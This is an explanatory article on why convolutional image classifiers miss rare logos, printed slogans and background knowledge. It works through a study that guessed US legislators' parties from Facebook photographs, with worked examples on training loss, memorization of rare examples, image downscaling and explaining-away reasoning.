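# Why image classifiers miss rare symbols, printed text and context that people understand

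## How a photo classifier learns from labels

A Democratic member of the US Congress posted a photograph on Facebook of a group of people in red T-shirts. A computer model trained to guess a politician's party from such pictures misclassified it as Republican. The people were volunteers for the nonprofit Habitat for Humanity, whose logo was on their shirts. In *Understanding the Political Ideology of Legislators from Social Media Images*, Xi, Ma and colleagues (2019) attribute the mistake to the symbol appearing too rarely for the model to learn it, whereas people can interpret it using what they already know.

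The model was an image classifier, a program that takes an image and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of labels. The labels may be "cat" and "dog", "pneumonia" and "healthy", or the names of two parties. Researchers gather a labelled dataset, which is a collection of images each paired with the answer the model should give. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those answers as closely as they can, so no programmer writes rules for telling the labels apart. The party model was a convolutional network, the usual design through the 2010s. This kind of network combines small local patterns in a picture into larger ones.

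### From pixels to a score

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2018), in *Image as Data*, a guide for political scientists, point out that this is a poor starting point compared with text. The word "election" has a meaning on its own, and a program can find it by comparing strings of letters, but a single pixel has no meaning. To detect something a person notices at once, such as a face or a line of print, a program has to do arithmetic on a very large number of pixels.

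The network starts by moving filters across the image. A filter is a small grid of numbers, usually fewer than ten on a side. At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value by the filter number over it and adds up the products. A filter with −1 down its left side and +1 down its right gives a sum of about zero over a plain wall and a large sum where dark changes to light from left to right, so it detects one kind of vertical edge. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero and, after some layers, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This last step, called pooling, shrinks the map and makes the pattern's exact position matter less. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, which lets it detect combinations of the earlier patterns.

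In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced the strongest responses in a trained network back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, and the third to textures, including mesh and printed text. The fourth responded to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

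At the end, the network takes a weighted sum of the values that remain and arrives at a raw score for each label. A function called softmax turns the raw scores x₁, x₂ and so on into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(label k) = exp(x_k) / [exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + … + exp(x_n)]

With two labels, a single raw score z is enough, and the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

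### How one photograph changes the weights

The numbers in the filters and in the final sum are the network's weights, and they usually start out as small random values. Training needs a measure of how far a score lies from its label. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is:

loss = −[ y · log ŷ + (1 − y) · log(1 − ŷ) ]

Here y is the label, say 1 for Republican and 0 for Democrat, and ŷ is the network's score. Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given photograph. When the label is 1, the loss is −log ŷ, which is 0.05 for a score of 0.95, 0.69 for 0.5 and 3.0 for 0.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

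Suppose the last layer has just two features, one for red clothing and one for a certain logo. A training photograph labelled Democrat (y = 0) shows many red shirts, so the red feature is 2. The logo is also in the picture, but no filter detects it, so the logo feature is 0. With weights of 0.4 and 0.1, the raw score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8, which the logistic function turns into ŷ = 0.69. The loss is −log(1 − 0.69), or 1.17.

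The training procedure then uses calculus to find which way to move each weight. For this loss, the slope for a final weight is (ŷ − y) times the value of its feature, which is 0.69 × 2 = 1.38 for red clothing and 0.69 × 0 = 0 for the logo. The procedure subtracts a small fraction of the slope, here one tenth, from each weight. The red weight falls from 0.4 to 0.262, and the logo weight does not change. The network would now give the same photograph a score of 0.63, with a loss of 0.99.

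Backpropagation carries the same calculation back through the earlier layers and corrects their filters too. If most of the red shirts in the collection belong to Republicans, later photographs raise the red weight again. The logo weight has not changed, although a person would have decided by the logo. To learn a logo feature, the network would have to adjust an existing filter gradually towards that shape, over many photographs in which the logo and the label occurred together.

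### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Few research projects have enough labelled photographs to train a large network from random weights. Most start from a network already trained on another dataset, and for years that dataset was nearly always ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 object categories, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each. The organisers collected candidates from Flickr and image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

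The initial training on ImageNet is called pretraining. For a new task, researchers copy the network's weights, replace its final layer with one for the new labels, and continue training on the new photographs. This further training is called fine-tuning. Xi and colleagues did this with a publicly available 34-layer network.

How well learned features transfer to new categories depends on the layer. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split the ImageNet categories at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then froze its lower layers and trained new upper layers on the other half. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell from the fourth layer on, partly because the higher copied layers had become specific to the old categories. Features transferred even less well when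 one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. When the copied layers were also trained on the new categories, the network beat one trained only on those categories by 1.6% on average, so traces of the old dataset survive extensive retraining. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that even the lowest layers can transfer badly when the new images differ from ImageNet in their fine-grained patterns. This is less of a problem for ordinary snapshots on Facebook.

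A party classifier therefore starts with good detectors for edges, textures and many objects, but with very little for words and emblems, because ImageNet labels only common nouns, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) observe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. This excludes proper nouns such as "Habitat for Humanity". Telling charity logos or slogans apart would hardly have lowered the loss on any of the 1,000 categories, so nothing in pretraining trained the filters to do so.

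Classifiers do become somewhat sensitive to print. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) stamped random seven-character strings onto 998 photographs and checked which output scores of 20 ImageNet networks could be used to distinguish the stamped pictures from the clean ones. For Latin letters, the most sensitive categories included "web site" and "book jacket". But a network can recognise a book jacket by detecting print, without reading the words. Radford and colleagues likewise say that ImageNet networks generally have features that respond to text but are too coarse for reading it. In one test, they turned sentences from film reviews into images and had models classify each review as favourable or unfavourable. The best of 56 comparison models, none of them trained by their caption method, got 59.0% right, while guessing gets about half.

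Even a feature that responds to printed text may have little effect on the label a classifier chooses. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture of a car and found that the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the score for the correct label depended most on the wheel.

### What a label leaves out

A label gives the right answer for an image but does not show which part of the image makes it right. ImageNet has one label per training image. Only about 40% of those images also have boxes marking where the object is, and ordinary classifier training does not use them. When the score for the correct label improves, the loss falls by the same amount whether the improvement came from the object or from something beside it.

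The best-known case is the "carton" category, where many training photographs have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, often with a web domain or a date in the corner, according to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022). A standard network from the PyTorch software library uses the characters as evidence for a carton. It learned this mistake even though the photographs do show cartons and are labeled correctly. Bykov and colleagues found the same sensitivity in categories such as "monitor", "broom" and "apron", and in one network it affected up to 285 of the 1,000 outputs. The sensitivity also carried over to a new task when they kept the pretrained features and retrained only the last layer. Dropping the 0.5% of features most sensitive to the characters reduced it considerably.

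Objects can mislead classifiers in the same way. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collects photographs of bird feeders without birds that four different networks all classify as "hummingbird". Because the networks share the error, the paper attributes it more to the contents of the training set than to any fault in the training. Classifiers do still use the labelled object. In the grey-square experiment, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the score for "Pomeranian". When the face was covered and a ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball".

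ImageNet's labels record somebody's judgment that the object is in the picture. A weak label comes from the source of an image, such as its owner or publisher, and involves no such judgment. The party classifier learned from weak labels, with every photograph on a Democrat's account counted as Democratic, whatever it showed. In many of those photographs, no part of the image makes the label right. Researchers accept this because weak labels take little work to collect. Radford and colleagues describe earlier work that trained networks on Instagram photographs using hashtags as labels, and fine-tuning those networks on ImageNet raised accuracy by more than 5%. With enough images, accidental links between common patterns and labels tend to cancel out, but this doesn't happen for a pattern that occurs in only a handful of photographs.

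### Symbols, scene text and context

A person who interprets the volunteers' photograph correctly could be using the meaning of a symbol, the words in the scene, or facts not shown in the image. A classifier would need something different for each.

A symbol has a settled meaning that its shape does not explain. Americans recognize an elephant as the symbol of the Republican Party, though nothing about the animal suggests the party's policies. A classifier can learn such a link from labels alone if its filters can detect the shape and the shape appears often enough with the same label. A rare symbol is one that appears too seldom in the training images for the classifier to learn its meaning, even if people know it well.

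Scene text, meaning words that appear in a photograph, is harder to learn this way. "Save the bridge" and "Raze the bridge" differ by two letters and mean opposite things. A classifier could learn to recognize one common slogan as a whole, as it would an emblem, but that would not help it with other slogans. Reading requires recognizing the letters in order, which optical character recognition (OCR) software does, and then some knowledge of the language. Text and symbols sometimes overlap, since many logos include the organization's name, which a viewer can read without having seen the logo before.

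Context is anything beyond an object that affects its meaning. Classifiers readily learn context that is visible in the photo, as the bird feeders show. Other context comes from prior knowledge, which is what an observer knows before seeing the image and uses to interpret it. For example, a person knows that Habitat for Humanity is a charity and that a politician of either party might help one. No photo's pixels contain these facts, so a classifier trained on photographs and party labels can at most substitute a visible pattern that happens to correlate with the right answer.

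Captions give a model more information than labels do. A caption can include a proper name, a verb, the occasion or the words on a banner, whereas a label is one choice from a fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their texts, and it scored 80.5% on the film-review test. Networks may also be able to learn features for print without captions. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained on two billion web images with no captions or labels. On questions about text and charts, the seven-billion-parameter network caught up with a CLIP model of the same size after enough training, and using a larger share of images containing text helped especially. Networks the team trained on ImageNet alone did worse on every measure and did not improve with size. To answer the questions,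 the team connected each network to a language model, so the features for print came from images, but the knowledge of what the words meant came largely from text.

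## Guessing a legislator's party from Facebook photographs

Political scientists usually infer a legislator's position from votes or speeches. Xi and colleagues examined whether the photographs that members of Congress post on Facebook hold the same information. They trained a classifier on party labels, compared its scores with voting records, and then asked people to guess the party from some of the same photographs. The example of the misclassified volunteers in red T-shirts comes from the comparison with people's guesses.

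### The photographs

In March 2016, a group of undergraduates and one of the researchers used automated scripts to download 296,461 images from the accounts of 319 members of the 114th Congress. Facebook's restrictions kept them from covering all 535 members. The collection is nearly three times as large as the one in *Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026), a study of legislators' Facebook pictures that used 103,920 images.

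The classifier used only a small part of the collection. Of the 319 politicians, 66 were women and 55 were non-white, and the two parties differ in their shares of both. A network trained on everyone could have scored well just by detecting whether the account's owner was a woman, without learning much about how the parties present themselves. The team therefore kept only white men with at least 150 photographs, chose 68 from each party, and drew 150 photographs at random from each account. This gave 20,400 photographs, half from each party, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

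Xi and colleagues also removed infographics by hand, meaning charts or text on a plain background. Democrats posted more of these, and the researchers did not think they conveyed the kind of visual message they were studying. That is debatable, because Joshi and Buntain (2021), in *Examining Similar and Ideologically Correlated Imagery in Online Political Communication*, kept infographics in their set of 486,604 Twitter images and found that liberal politicians share a larger proportion of them, so they are part of how the parties differ. Removing infographics took a lot of printed text out of the training set, but photographs of people with signs or slogans stayed in.

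### Accuracy on single photographs

The team fine-tuned ResNet-34, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, to estimate the probability that each photograph came from a Republican's account. They divided the politicians into ten groups, trained on nine and measured accuracy on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. They put all of a politician's photographs in the same group because these repeatedly show the same face, and often the same office. If some had been in the training set and others in the test set, the network could have matched the face and returned the party that went with it.

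The classifier got 59.28% of single photographs right, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the ten runs. This is only modestly better than a coin toss, but the weak labels made high accuracy unlikely. If a share s of the photographs gave the party away completely and the network guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy would be s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 59.28% when s is about 19%. The real clues are probably weaker than that and spread over more photographs.

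The team ran the photographs through Google's Vision API, a commercial service that labels images. The label "military officer" appeared on 5.83% of Republican photographs and 3.82% of Democratic ones, so guessing "Republican" for every photograph with that label would be right about 60% of the time. "Sea" separated the parties more strongly than any other label. About 82% of the photographs with that label came from Democrats, but it appeared on only 1.3% of Democratic photographs and 0.29% of Republican ones. Smiles were far more common but much less useful for guessing party. A separate network classified 71.4% of the Republican politicians' faces as happy, compared with 65.4% of the Democrats'.

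These counts describe the photographs but do not prove that the party classifier relied on the same things. For six pictures, the team made heat maps of the regions that most affected the score. The maps highlighted a military band, an American flag and neckties in photographs classified as conservative. In those classified as liberal, they highlighted construction workers' hard hats, a woman with a protest sign, and two people from minority groups.

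### Why 150 weak guesses beat one

Accuracy rose to 82.35% (112 of the 136 men) when the team averaged the scores of all of a politician's photographs and guessed his party from the average.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose each photograph points to the right party with probability p = 0.593, independently of the others, and the majority decides. With three photographs, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

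p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.64

The majority guess is right 67% of the time with five photographs and about 99% of the time with 150. With 150, right guesses outnumber wrong ones by 28 on average. Chance typically moves that lead up or down by about 12, so wrong guesses rarely win. The lead grows in proportion to the number of photographs, while the chance variation grows only with its square root. Xi and colleagues averaged scores instead of counting votes, but errors cancel in much the same way.

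The real figure is well below 99% because photographs from one account are not independent. In *Jury Theorems*, a survey of the mathematics of majority decisions, Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that large groups remain fallible because voters often share the same evidence, which sometimes misleads them all. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, adding jurors will not prevent his conviction. Under conditions that allow for such cases, larger groups still do better on the whole, but their accuracy levels off below 100%.

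A Democrat whose district has a large military base might post photographs of soldiers week after week. Most of his photographs would then suggest the wrong party, and averaging 150 of them would only make the wrong answer more certain. Something similar probably happened with many of the 24 politicians whom the classifier got wrong.

### Party or ideology?

Xi and colleagues also claim that the scores measure how liberal or conservative politicians are, as well as their party. They compared politicians' average scores with their NOMINATE scores, which political scientists calculate from recorded votes in Congress. According to Voteview's *Member Ideology Data* (2021), the first dimension of NOMINATE is often interpreted as economic liberalism and conservatism, and the method assumes that members hold one position throughout their careers.

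The correlation between the two scores was 0.67 across both parties, but only 0.26 among Democrats and 0.23 among Republicans. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other explains, which is 45% across both parties, 7% among Democrats and 5% among Republicans.

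Most of the overall correlation could come from guessing the party. A two-way guess that is right for 82.35% of the men in each party has a correlation of 0.65 with party. Party strongly predicts voting because the parties now hardly overlap. Axios (2022) reported a Pew Research Center analysis that found about two dozen moderates in Congress, down from 160 in 1971–72. So the photographs contain some information about who is more conservative than his party colleagues, but much less than the figure of 0.67 suggests.

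Joshi and Buntain later reached 0.85 overall, 0.53 among Democrats and 0.29 among Republicans, with infographics included and no restriction to white men.

### People and the classifier on the same photographs

For the human comparison, Xi and colleagues randomly chose two photographs of each of the 136 politicians, 272 in all. They recruited raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them one photograph at a time. If a rater recognised the politician, the team discarded that answer. Fifty people rated each photograph, and the team used the majority answer, adding an extra rater to break the tie in three cases.

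People got 61.0% right and the classifier 63.6%. The two confusion matrices, which set the guesses against the true parties, allow a breakdown by party:

| Photographs from | People right | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats (136) | 72 (52.9%) | 88 (64.7%) |
| Republicans (136) | 94 (69.1%) | 85 (62.5%) |
| Both (272) | 166 (61.0%) | 173 (63.6%) |

The overall difference is seven photographs, which was not statistically significant. Xi and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the photographs that one side got right and the other got wrong. The table is enough to confirm their result. The classifier was right on 16 more of the Democratic photographs and 9 fewer of the Republican ones, so the two sides must have differed on at least 25 photographs. If they differed on exactly 25, the test statistic is (16 − 9)² / 25 = 1.96, below the 3.84 needed for significance at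 the usual 5% level. If they differed on more, the statistic is smaller.

The totals were similar, but the results for the two parties differed greatly. People did little better than chance on Democrats because they answered "Republican" for 158 of the 272 photographs. Xi and colleagues suggest that this may be because every politician in the set was male. A white man in Congress is more likely to be a Republican than a Democrat, so favoring "Republican" is sensible in general, but it lowered the raters' accuracy here because the researchers had balanced the parties. The classifier had trained on the same balance and chose "Democrat" 139 times and "Republican" 133 times.

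The 50 raters together did no better than this, probably because they were all looking at the same picture with many of the same assumptions. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make. If each rater had been right 55% of the time and they had erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 76% of the photographs. Xi and colleagues report only the majority answers, so the accuracy of individual raters is unknown.

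### Which photographs fooled whom

Xi and colleagues explain the errors with a selection of photographs, each shown with the human and classifier scores. The classifier was wrong on 99 of the 272 photographs and people on 106, and the selection covers only some of these. The examples show kinds of mistakes that can happen but not how often each occurs, because the researchers did not count the errors by cause. The published totals are consistent with any number from 9 to 99 photographs that people got right and the classifier got wrong. The reasons given for the raters' answers are the researchers' own interpretations.

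People and the classifier both correctly assigned photographs with children, Latino people or a rainbow (the LGBT symbol) to Democrats, and photographs with military officers or elderly people to Republicans. The classifier apparently learned to link the rainbow to a party from labels alone. The same clues also misled both people and the classifier, for example when a Democrat posed with military officers or a Republican posed with children.

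A Democrat's photograph showing a yacht misled the people but not the classifier. The people guessed Republican, apparently because they took the yacht as a sign of wealth.

Race also misled raters, who tended to guess that a Republican was a Democrat when he appeared with non-white people. An earlier experiment supports this explanation more firmly than the selected photographs can. In *Photographic home styles in Congress*, Anastasopoulos, Badani and colleagues (2016) showed 1,072 people one of several photographs of Lou Barletta, a Republican congressman whom fewer than 1% recognised. The photographs had the same background but different companions. When Barletta stood next to African-Americans, 62% of respondents guessed that he was a Democrat, compared with 36% to 44% for the other photographs.

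The stereotype has some basis in what politicians post. An automated classifier labelled 12.8% of the faces around Democratic politicians in the Facebook photographs as Black, compared with 6.4% of those around Republicans. A person who uses this clue will be right more often than wrong across many photographs, but will still misjudge a Republican like Barletta.

The classifier had an advantage over the human raters with the Capitol building. The building appears more often in Republicans' photographs, and Xi and colleagues think the raters may not have associated it with the party. They had little reason to, since members of both parties work there. Seeing the difference requires comparing many accounts, which is roughly what training on party labels does.

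People did better on photographs with political slogans. One Democrat's picture included the words "End Racial Profiling", and one Republican's the words "DEFUND OBAMACARE". For anyone who can read them and follows American politics, these words are a much stronger clue than a uniform or a smile. The End Racial Profiling Act of 2015 had 24 Senate cosponsors, 23 Democrats and one Independent Democrat, according to ProPublica's page on the bill, *S.1056*. The House voted in 2013 to defund Obamacare, the health insurance law passed under President Obama, with 228 Republicans and two Democrats in favour, according to PolitiFact's *Fact checking Ted Cruz*. The classifier got both photographs wrong. Xi and colleagues put this down to its inability to recognise text, and say that in other pictures it failed to recognise people.

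The Habitat for Humanity volunteers belong with these cases, though the logo is a less direct clue than a slogan. Red clothing points weakly towards Republicans. In photographs that male candidates posted during the 2018 campaign, Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld found the label "Red" on 2.34% of Republican images and 1.25% of Democratic ones. A person who recognises the logo knows why everyone is wearing the same shirt and no longer has reason to treat its colour as a sign of party, but the logo doesn't give them a reason to guess Democrat. The raters chose the right party, but they may have relied on something else in the photograph.

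## Why that classifier missed the logo and the slogans

Xi and colleagues say the model made the mistake about the red T-shirts because the logo was rare, and the mistakes about slogans because it couldn't recognize text. Both explanations are incomplete. The logo may also have been too small for the network to detect, and even if the network had detected it, it would have needed to infer that a charity's shirt doesn't indicate the wearer's political party. More photographs would help with a rare symbol and larger images with a small one, but the network would need another source of knowledge about charities.

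### Many photographs, few politicians

The party classifier learned from 20,400 photographs, but they came from only 136 politicians, and the number of politicians matters more for learning how a symbol relates to party. A congressman who visits a building site may post thirty pictures showing the same logo. All thirty have the same party label because they come from the same account, so together they are hardly better evidence about the logo than one picture would be.

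Suppose that a symbol has nothing to do with party and that k politicians use it. Each of them is about equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican, so the chance that all k belong to the same party is about:

2 × (1/2)^k

The factor of 2 is there because the politicians could all belong to either party. The chance is 50% for two politicians and 6% for five. Suppose, for illustration, that the photographs contained 1,000 meaningless symbols, each used by two politicians. About 500 of them would appear only in one party's photographs, and each of those would look like a perfect clue to a politician's party.

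Some rare symbols are partisan, but the labels look the same for partisan and nonpartisan symbols. The last column below shows a hypothetical case in which one symbol in ten belongs to a single party and the other nine have no connection with any party.

| Politicians using the symbol | Chance that a meaningless symbol appears in one party only | Share of one-party symbols that are really partisan |
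|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% |
| 5 | 6% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 98% |

If a symbol appears with just two politicians, both from the same party, anyone who concluded that it was a party symbol would be wrong more than four times in five. A better training procedure would not help, because the labels contain no further information about the symbol.

Xi and colleagues' testing method made the shortage a little worse, because the network never trained on the man whose photographs it was classifying. It could learn the Habitat for Humanity logo only from other men's accounts. If three men in the collection had posted the logo, at most two were left to learn from, and there was roughly a one-in-four chance that both were Republicans. Detecting the logo would then have raised the network's confidence in the wrong answer. If only the Democrat had posted it, the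 logo never appeared in training. Xi and colleagues do not report how many accounts showed the logo.

Political scientists have the same problem with words. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow and colleagues (2019) define the partisanship of congressional speech as how easily an observer could guess a member's party from a single utterance. They show that standard measures of it are severely biased when the sample is finite and speakers have many phrases to choose from. This can happen because a phrase spoken only once comes from only one party, so a simple count shows differences even between parties that talk alike.

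### Learning from a single example

Neural networks usually fit nearly every training image, including the oddities and the mislabeled ones, even though ignoring rare patterns might seem safest given these odds. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of why fitting them all can be the best thing to do.

The theory treats each label as a mixture of many kinds of image. "Bird", for instance, covers many species, some photographed close up and others in the sky. A few kinds are common. The rest, called the long tail, are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. A learner often can't label a kind correctly until it has trained on an example of it.

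An image may be the only one of its kind among n training images. If that kind has a frequency of around 1/n, it will probably turn up again, and remembering its label will help. If the kind is so rare that it will almost never recur, remembering the label is useless but does little harm. A single example is not enough to tell the two cases apart, so a learner has to memorize both kinds of label to keep the useful ones.

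Feldman calculates what it costs not to. In his basic model, each example that appears once and that the learner fails to fit raises the expected error by:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a kind of image, and E is an average over the frequencies a kind might have. The chance of drawing a kind exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared once. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 kinds, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the learner doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. A learner that fits none of them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible. The best possible error is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

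This works only if the labels are fairly reliable. When Feldman allows for mislabeled examples, he multiplies the benefit of memorizing an example by a margin, which is the probability that its label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. The margin should be large for ImageNet, where people checked the labels, but it is likely to be small for party labels. Suppose that seeing a logo on one Democrat's account raises the chance that the next photograph with that logo is also a Democrat's from 50% to 55%. The margin is then 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so memorizing the logo is worth only a tenth as much as it would be if the labels were certain. The theory therefore gives a network good reason to remember a rare bird, but much less reason to remember a charity's logo in this task.

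Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They measured how far a network had memorized a training image by how much more likely it was to label that image correctly after training on the full set than after training on the same set without the image. The influence of a training image on a test image is the same difference, measured on the test image. Leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn, often enough for a usable estimate, would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was missing from about 30% of the training sets, so they could use the same networks to make the comparison for every image. They did the same with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which contains small pictures in 100 categories.

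About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same category by at least 15 points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended in this way on just one training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the paired test images fell from 72% to 45%.

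A network can therefore learn something useful from one photograph, but it seems to learn mostly how that photograph looks. The strongest influences nearly always came from near-duplicates or pictures taken on the same occasion, and in most of the other pairs the two images also looked very similar. Xi and colleagues removed most of this help when they separated the politicians, since pictures of one building site would usually be on one account. Photographs of different crews at different houses may have little in common except the logo.

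Researchers still disagree about how much the memorization scores show. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cites supporting experiments with images and with text, but warns that memorizing wrong patterns can hurt accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how well a network can predict random labels assigned to its training images, and finds no correlation with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100. One reason is that when two training images are nearly identical, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so neither gets a high score even if the network has memorized both. The paper concludes that memorization and accuracy on new images are not directly linked. This is a fair objection to the score as a measure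 of memorization, but it doesn't change the result of the removal experiment, in which accuracy on those test images collapsed after a small set of training images was removed.

Another weakness of rarity as an explanation for the missed logo is that networks can learn some patterns from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a meaningless pattern to a few training images of one category. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the score for that category rose by more than 10 percentage points. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, altering one to three of at least 50,000 training images had a marked effect. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect.

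They also tested natural features with a network pretrained on ImageNet. They removed training photographs with a particular setting, such as autumn or water, then put back a few that all showed the same category of object. Putting back ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly changed the predictions in five of nine trials. A few Habitat photographs might therefore have had some effect on the party classifier if the logo had filled the frame the way autumn leaves do.

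### Eleven pixels for a logo

Networks such as the one Xi and colleagues used normally take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and software shrinks larger photographs to fit. Xi and colleagues do not report their input size, but if they used the usual one, a logo 60 pixels wide in a photograph 1,200 pixels square would shrink to:

60 × 224 / 1,200 = 11.2 pixels

The logo would shrink from as many as 3,600 pixels to about 125. The name "Habitat for Humanity" has 20 characters, counting the spaces, so if it ran across the logo on one line, each character would get about half a pixel of width, too little for anyone to read. The raters presumably saw larger versions of the photographs, which would have given them information that the classifier never received.

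The network then loses more detail. The first layers of ResNet-34 reduce the 224-pixel grid to 56 by 56, so the logo is about three cells across. The last feature maps are 7 by 7, and the network averages the 49 cells in each before it computes a score. A feature that appears in one cell contributes a forty-ninth of its strength to the average.

Classifiers have trouble with objects that fill only a small part of an image, even at full resolution. Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, trained networks to decide whether an image full of handwritten digits contained a 3. They kept the digits at 28 pixels and enlarged the canvas from 64 to 1,024 pixels, adding more digits as it grew, so the 3 took up a smaller share of the image without losing any detail. With 11,276 training images, half of them containing a 3, the networks did reasonably well when the digit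 covered more than 0.3% of the image, but poorly or no better than chance when it covered less.

The logo in the example above covers 0.25% of the picture. A white emblem on a red shirt may be easier to find than one digit among hundreds, so 0.3% is not a general limit. But Pawlowski and colleagues also found that the number of training images needed rises rapidly as the object gets smaller. This probably applies to logos too, and the party classifier had few examples of logos, small or large. ImageNet pretraining would not have made up for the shortage, since objects in ImageNet fill at least 1% of the picture.

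Size is a weaker explanation for the missed slogans. A protest sign 400 pixels wide in the same photograph would shrink to 75 pixels. If "End Racial Profiling" took up three lines, the longest word would still have about eight pixels per letter, and old dot-matrix displays used only five. A person could read that sign in the shrunken picture, but the network could not because neither ImageNet nor the party labels had trained it to read.

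Party labels are a poor way to teach a network to read. Most slogans appear on few accounts, so the odds in the table apply to each slogan separately. People can read a slogan they haven't seen before because its letters and words recur elsewhere. The network would have had to learn the alphabet and the meanings of words from a label with two possible values. When the same words recur in many labeled photographs, a classifier can learn to recognize some of them whole, as one trained on storefronts did. The text-heavy infographics that Xi and colleagues removed might not have helped much. Democrats posted more of them, so the network could have lowered its loss by detecting a chart or a plain background, without learning any words.

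### How the logo accounts for the red shirts

Even if the network had detected the logo perfectly, it would have needed a kind of reasoning called explaining away to use the logo as a well-informed person would. Pearl and Russell (2000), in *Bayesian Networks*, illustrate this with wet pavement, which makes it more likely both that it has rained and that a sprinkler was on. Someone who then learns that the sprinkler was on has less reason to believe that it rained. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* works through a similar case with wet grass, in which the probability that the sprinkler was on drops from 0.43 to 0.19 once it is known to be raining.

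A group in red shirts also has more than one possible cause. The people may have chosen the color themselves, which Republicans do somewhat more often, or a charity may have handed out the shirts. Take 1,000 photographs from each party, with invented numbers. Among the Republican photographs, 20 show groups who chose red themselves, and among the Democratic ones, 8 do. Another 2 from each party show Habitat volunteers in red. For a viewer who notices only the red shirts, the probability that the photograph is a Republican's is:

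(20 + 2) / (20 + 2 + 8 + 2) = 22/32 = 69%

A viewer who recognizes the logo can leave out the groups who chose the color themselves:

2 / (2 + 2) = 50%

The logo has cancelled the clue from the color, but it hasn't pointed to the Democrats.

There is good evidence that Habitat is not a party symbol. In a 1997 resolution, the House of Representatives called on its members to build two homes in Washington with the charity. According to the Congressional Record, the Republican Speaker, Newt Gingrich, and Louis Stokes, a Democrat, appeared together at the project's announcement. Members of both parties took part in another Habitat build in 2004, according to the Corporation for National and Community Service's *AmeriCorps Helps Congress Build America* (2004). This doesn't prove that the parties post Habitat photographs equally often. If Democrats posted three for every two from Republicans, the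 logo would lower the probability that the poster was a Republican to 40%, so it would be a mild clue to party.

Explaining away is awkward for a network because its last layer only adds up weighted features. Pearl and Russell considered it especially hard to model naturally in neural networks. In the earlier worked example, the red feature had a value of 2 and a weight of 0.4, which gave a raw score of 0.8 and a probability of 69%. If the logo feature has a value of 1, a weight of −0.8 would bring the probability down to 50%, as it should. But the same weight would give volunteers in white Habitat shirts a probability of 31% and classify them as Democrats for no reason. The network needs a feature that responds to red shirts only when the logo is absent. A network with several layers can compute such a feature, but it has to learn it from photographs of red shirts both with and without the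 logo.

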